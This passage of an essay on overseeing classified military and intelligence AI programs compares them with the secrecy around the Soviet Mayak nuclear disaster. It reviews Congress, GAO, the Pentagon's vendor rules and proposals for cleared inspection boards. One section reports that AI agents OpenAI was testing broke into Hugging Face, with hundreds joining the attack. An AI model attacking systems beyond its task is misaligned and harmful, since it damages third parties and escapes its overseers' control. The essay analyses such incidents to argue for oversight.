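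Congress is the main outside check on classified AI programs. Members of its intelligence and defense committees can receive classified information, hold closed hearings and demand documents. Both of GAO's 2026 reviews began with requests in Senate committee reports. But for the Pentagon's most sensitive programs, the secretary may inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee, who cannot discuss what they hear with most of their own staff. If a chair could not describe an AI system to the committee's AI specialist, the specialist could not help.

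Control of the committees also changes with elections. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and will control the committees from 3 January 2027. The new chairs will have a stronger political reason than the outgoing ones to question a Republican administration's programs. Soviet elections could not have produced a committee chairman hostile to Slavsky.

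The accord that the heads of several technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 adds little oversight of classified AI programs. It includes internal controls and outside auditors. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". These measures might cover a model while its maker still controls it, but they do not bind an agency that runs the model on a classified network, and an auditor without a clearance could not inspect it there.

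The other is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. (He has told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* lists Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, as another member. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, and Michael's organization now includes the Pentagon's chief AI office, so both would be examining programs in their own chains of command. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

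The task force still has one relevant assignment, which is to review how the government receives reports of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the task force's charter. Its findings are due 120 days after it began, around the start of February 2027. It is unclear whether the review covers incidents in classified systems.

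### Who can order a halt

A commander or agency head can stop using a system at any time, and Congress can cut off its funding. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a secretive Pentagon project to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts of the project had continued at the NSA under other names.

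The companies that make the models once had some power of this kind. Nguyen traces the current rules to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

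The June memorandum settled part of that dispute in the government's favor. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year.

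There is a good argument for this, since a supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would itself be a hazard, and nobody elected its executives. But a company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model after delivery now needs permission to withdraw or repair it from the government organization that uses the model. Nguyen thinks it is still unsettled who decides what counts as lawful use, and that Congress should settle it.

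### Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private companies as well as armies, but the law applies to any later civilian use of such a system. Britain made a similar distinction in 1959, when it licensed commercial reactors but exempted Windscale.

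The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so oversight varies by country. The Netherlands has one of the stronger arrangements. Its Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services can inspect the files of the two Dutch services and publishes reports. Under a temporary law in force since July 2024, it can also order the services to stop some cyber operations. The committee oversees the services' investigative powers, including ones that use AI, but not the army's weapons. Its authority shows that outsiders with security clearances can have the power to halt secret work.

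### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, made the fullest study of the problem of overseeing classified AI programs in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. In a podcast about the book, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) explain that the outer box is the secrecy around national security work and the inner box is the AI itself, whose reasoning even its users often cannot follow.

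Patel's review explains how the two boxes combine. A government lawyer with every clearance may still be unable to trace the data behind a targeting algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may learn that a strike killed the wrong people but not that a computer picked the target, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also doubts that Congress is eager to look, because both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China. She observes that the only substantive rules on the executive branch's use of AI for national security have come from the executive branch itself.

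Secrecy alone blocked oversight at Mayak, because any explosives specialist who got past it could have understood the danger in tank 14. A cleared inspector of a classified AI program may face a system that its own operators do not understand. Deeks's case is therefore harder than the Soviet one, and access alone would help an AI inspector less than it would have helped someone reading the logbooks at Mayak.

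Patel agrees with most of this but finds the remedies modest. She doubts that technology companies will restrain agencies that buy from them and is not optimistic that the military will voluntarily explain itself to the public, as Deeks urges. She also asks whether Deeks thinks the executive's existing rules are any good.

### The argument from Mayak

Set out in steps, the argument that Kyshtym is a warning about classified AI runs as follows:

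1. The operator judges the safety of its own work.
2. Secrecy keeps away the people most likely to notice a mistake.
3. Outsiders can learn about harm only from the operator's data.
4. Hazards therefore last longer than they would under outside scrutiny.

The conclusion also assumes that the operator will tolerate more risk than an outsider would, since a perfectly cautious operator could judge itself in secret without harm. Mayak's managers accepted more risk to produce plutonium, and the Pentagon's leaders have openly stated a similar preference. In January 2026, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ. Clayton has said that the risk of not being first is high.

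They may be right about the risk, as Stalin's physicists may have been right that their country needed a bomb, but an outsider would still weigh it differently. Some of the harm from a bad system falls on the military itself. Soldiers can die when their equipment misidentifies targets, which gives commanders a reason to demand good testing. The incentive is weaker when the mistakes harm foreign civilians or people whom an agency wrongly puts under surveillance. Mayak likewise had less incentive to prevent harm to the people along the Techa.

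#### Does the operator judge itself?

In the United States, the executive branch mostly oversees its own classified AI programs. It writes the limits, runs the tests and decides when to stop. But the resemblance to Mayak is loose, because the Government Accountability Office could count the vacancies in the Pentagon's oversight office and publish the number. In 1957, nobody outside Minsredmash, the Soviet nuclear weapons ministry, could have found out how many of tank 14's gauges worked.

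GAO's reports are also evidence about the limits of this check. GAO found the problems in public parts of the department's work, and its recommendations are not binding. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations on AI but had carried out neither as of 22 October. That was eight days after the report appeared, so it is too early to conclude much from the delay.

#### Does secrecy keep away those who would notice?

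Secrecy at Mayak kept information almost completely from doctors, explosives experts and villagers, and no civilian version of tank 14 existed for a chemist to study. Private companies, by contrast, build many AI models, and the agencies are buying versions of products that businesses and millions of ordinary people also use. Academic researchers, rival companies and hobbyists find and publish flaws in these products, and a cleared engineer at the Pentagon can read about a weakness the same day.

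That advantage shrinks as the government adapts a model. The June memorandum allows agencies to customize commercial systems or build their own. A model's behavior also depends on the data it receives, the tools it can use and the instructions it follows, and in a classified program all of these are secret. Public testing could reveal that a model tends to invent facts, but not that an analyst's software passes them to a targeting office.

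Company employees sometimes notice what agencies would prefer to keep quiet. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects in drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon found other contractors, and GAO still describes Maven as a flagship project. The protest changed who did the work and led to a public debate that no employee of Combine 817 could have started, but it did not enable anyone outside to check the system.

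#### Can outsiders learn of harm for themselves?

The best recent test is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the site between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible.

On 26 August OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The public had a detailed account within six weeks, whereas the Soviet Union took nearly 32 years to provide a much shorter account of the Kyshtym disaster.

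If the agents had belonged to a classified program, Hugging Face could still have found the intrusion on its own servers and announced it. It would have seen an unknown attacker, probably one that looked like a foreign intelligence service. The agency responsible could have failed to recognize the attack, as OpenAI did at first, or recognized it and kept silent. Only the agency would have held the agents' messages. METR and Redwood had access because OpenAI let outsiders in under pressure from the publicity. In a secret program, investigators would have needed security clearances from the government. If the victim had been another classified network, or a foreign ministry that prefers not to admit its breaches, the intrusion might not have been announced at all.

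Wrong decisions inside a classified system would be even harder to detect from outside. Neighbors can see a missile's crater and count the dead, but they can't tell from the crater whether a person or a program chose the target. Someone wrongly placed on a watch list may notice only that airlines keep stopping them. Courts have already faced this difficulty with secret surveillance. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their communications.

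Radioactive fallout is much easier to trace than a software failure. A plant cannot recover the strontium-90 it releases, and Medvedev could infer the accident from its traces about twenty years later. A software failure can leave no evidence outside the operator's logs, which the operator can delete. Failures in classified AI programs can therefore be harder to detect than the one at Mayak, which strengthens the argument drawn from Mayak.

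Logs of AI systems record far more than the instruments at Mayak did. If an agency keeps the logs and an inspector can read them, the inspector could reconstruct a decision step by step, which nobody can do for the radiation doses in the reactor hall in 1949. Record-keeping rules may therefore matter more for AI than they did for plutonium.

#### Do hazards last longer?

Mayak's history only partly supports this conclusion. The plant corrected its practices on the Techa when it could do so without reducing output, but hazards lasted for years where fixing them would have reduced plutonium output or cost a great deal of money.

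If the pattern holds for AI, agencies will fix ordinary faults without outside help, because a program that crashes or misreads a map annoys the people who use it. It is less certain that they will act on a valuable system that carries a risk its operators have never seen happen, as the waste store at Mayak did for four years. Withdrawing such a system would mean giving up an advantage because of an accident that might never occur.

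AI may be easier to withdraw than a reactor. Operators can switch back to an earlier model in hours, and many can return to their previous staff and methods. That becomes harder as an organization cuts those staff and builds its plans around the new system. Operators also have less time to catch a failure. Tank 14 took about ten weeks to boil dry, so a monthly inspection could have caught the problem, while the agents at Hugging Face did their damage in three days.

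### Proposals for cleared oversight

Deeks would begin with a statute that, as Patel summarizes it, would restrict high-risk uses of AI, ban AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons, and require the executive to report certain uses to Congress. It would be modeled on existing laws on covert action, offensive cyber operations and the use of force. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. Deeks would also create a joint committee on AI so that a few legislators and their staff could build expertise.

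Patel's main objection is that these notification laws assume separate events. A president signs an order for a covert operation on a particular day, but a system that helps run a battlefield may be working all the time. Congress would have to decide which of thousands of AI-assisted decisions must be reported, because reporting all of them would tell legislators no more than reporting none. It would also have to find people able to judge the reports.

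Incident reports would avoid some of this difficulty, because an accident is an event. The June memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include dealing with performance failures, data loss and attacks, but the phrase appears nowhere else in its public text. A useful reporting rule would need a wider definition, because a target-recognition system that performs exactly as it did in testing and still identifies a school bus as a target has not suffered a "performance degradation", although someone ought to report it. The rule would also have to require that reports go to someone outside the operator's chain of command. Otherwise operators would review their own accidents, as the Soviet ministry did through the commission that Slavsky chaired.

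Agencies can object that a collection of such reports would show enemies how to defeat American weapons. This objection is serious and applies more strongly to AI than to waste tanks, since an enemy who knows which images confuse a system can exploit the weakness the next day. Classifying the reports solves this problem only if the readers are few and careful. It also prevents other organizations from learning about the danger, as Macmillan's suppression of the Windscale report did. One compromise would be to circulate technical warnings among cleared agencies and publish only the number and general type of incidents.

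Another proposal is a permanent board of experts with security clearances. Deeks suggests the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model. It sits within the executive branch, has access to classified information, and has published reports on previously secret surveillance programs. Patel supports the idea but says that Congress would have to greatly expand the board's mission and resources. In January 2025 the president removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum the same month, so any new board would need members who stay on until their successors arrive.

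An inspection board for classified AI programs would cost little compared with the programs themselves. The nuclear safety board spends roughly $40 million a year, about 0.3 percent of the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems for fiscal 2026. Finding staff would be a more serious problem. Specialists who understand advanced AI and can obtain a clearance are in demand at the companies and agencies the board would inspect, so many of its members would come from those employers and might hope to return. The board would also need the AI system's logs, a secure place to run its own tests, and a rule requiring agencies to keep their records.

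Patel also suggests smaller changes to existing offices. Each agency's chief AI officer both promotes AI and checks that it is safe, and Congress could separate the two duties. She warns that a separate safety office might be cut off from the real decisions. Something similar happened to Mayak's doctors while the plant withheld the dose records. She also proposes that Congress set minimum numbers of oversight staff and let them report directly to its committees. The collapse of staffing at the Pentagon's testing office has strengthened the case for this proposal since she made it in July 2025.

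She also argues that the government can publish more than it says it can. The court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance meets in secret, but Congress required the government to review the court's important rulings for release. The public has since learned from redacted versions how some programs work and when agencies broke the rules. A similar review could cover lists of AI systems. Nguyen, who is far more sympathetic to the administration's approach, wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law and pay for independent evaluation.

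The usual objection to such oversight is that it would slow the United States down, but the delay depends on the proposal. An incident report delays nothing, because the system is already in use, and a board that only advises can work alongside a program. Requiring an outsider's approval before deployment could add months, and a cautious inquiry can take much longer, as the six years spent on Hanford's ferrocyanide showed. Supporters of testing answer that it saves time later. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", and GAO argues that troops adopt systems more quickly when they trust them. This is plausible for faults that users would meet in the field, but weaker for rare disasters, because a program that skips the tests will usually avoid one anyway.

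The proposed board, as Patel describes it, would have no power to halt a program. Deeks would leave that to Congress, which would pass laws forbidding certain uses in advance. This is reasonable for weapons that a commander may need at short notice, but the agency using a particular system would still decide whether to suspend it.
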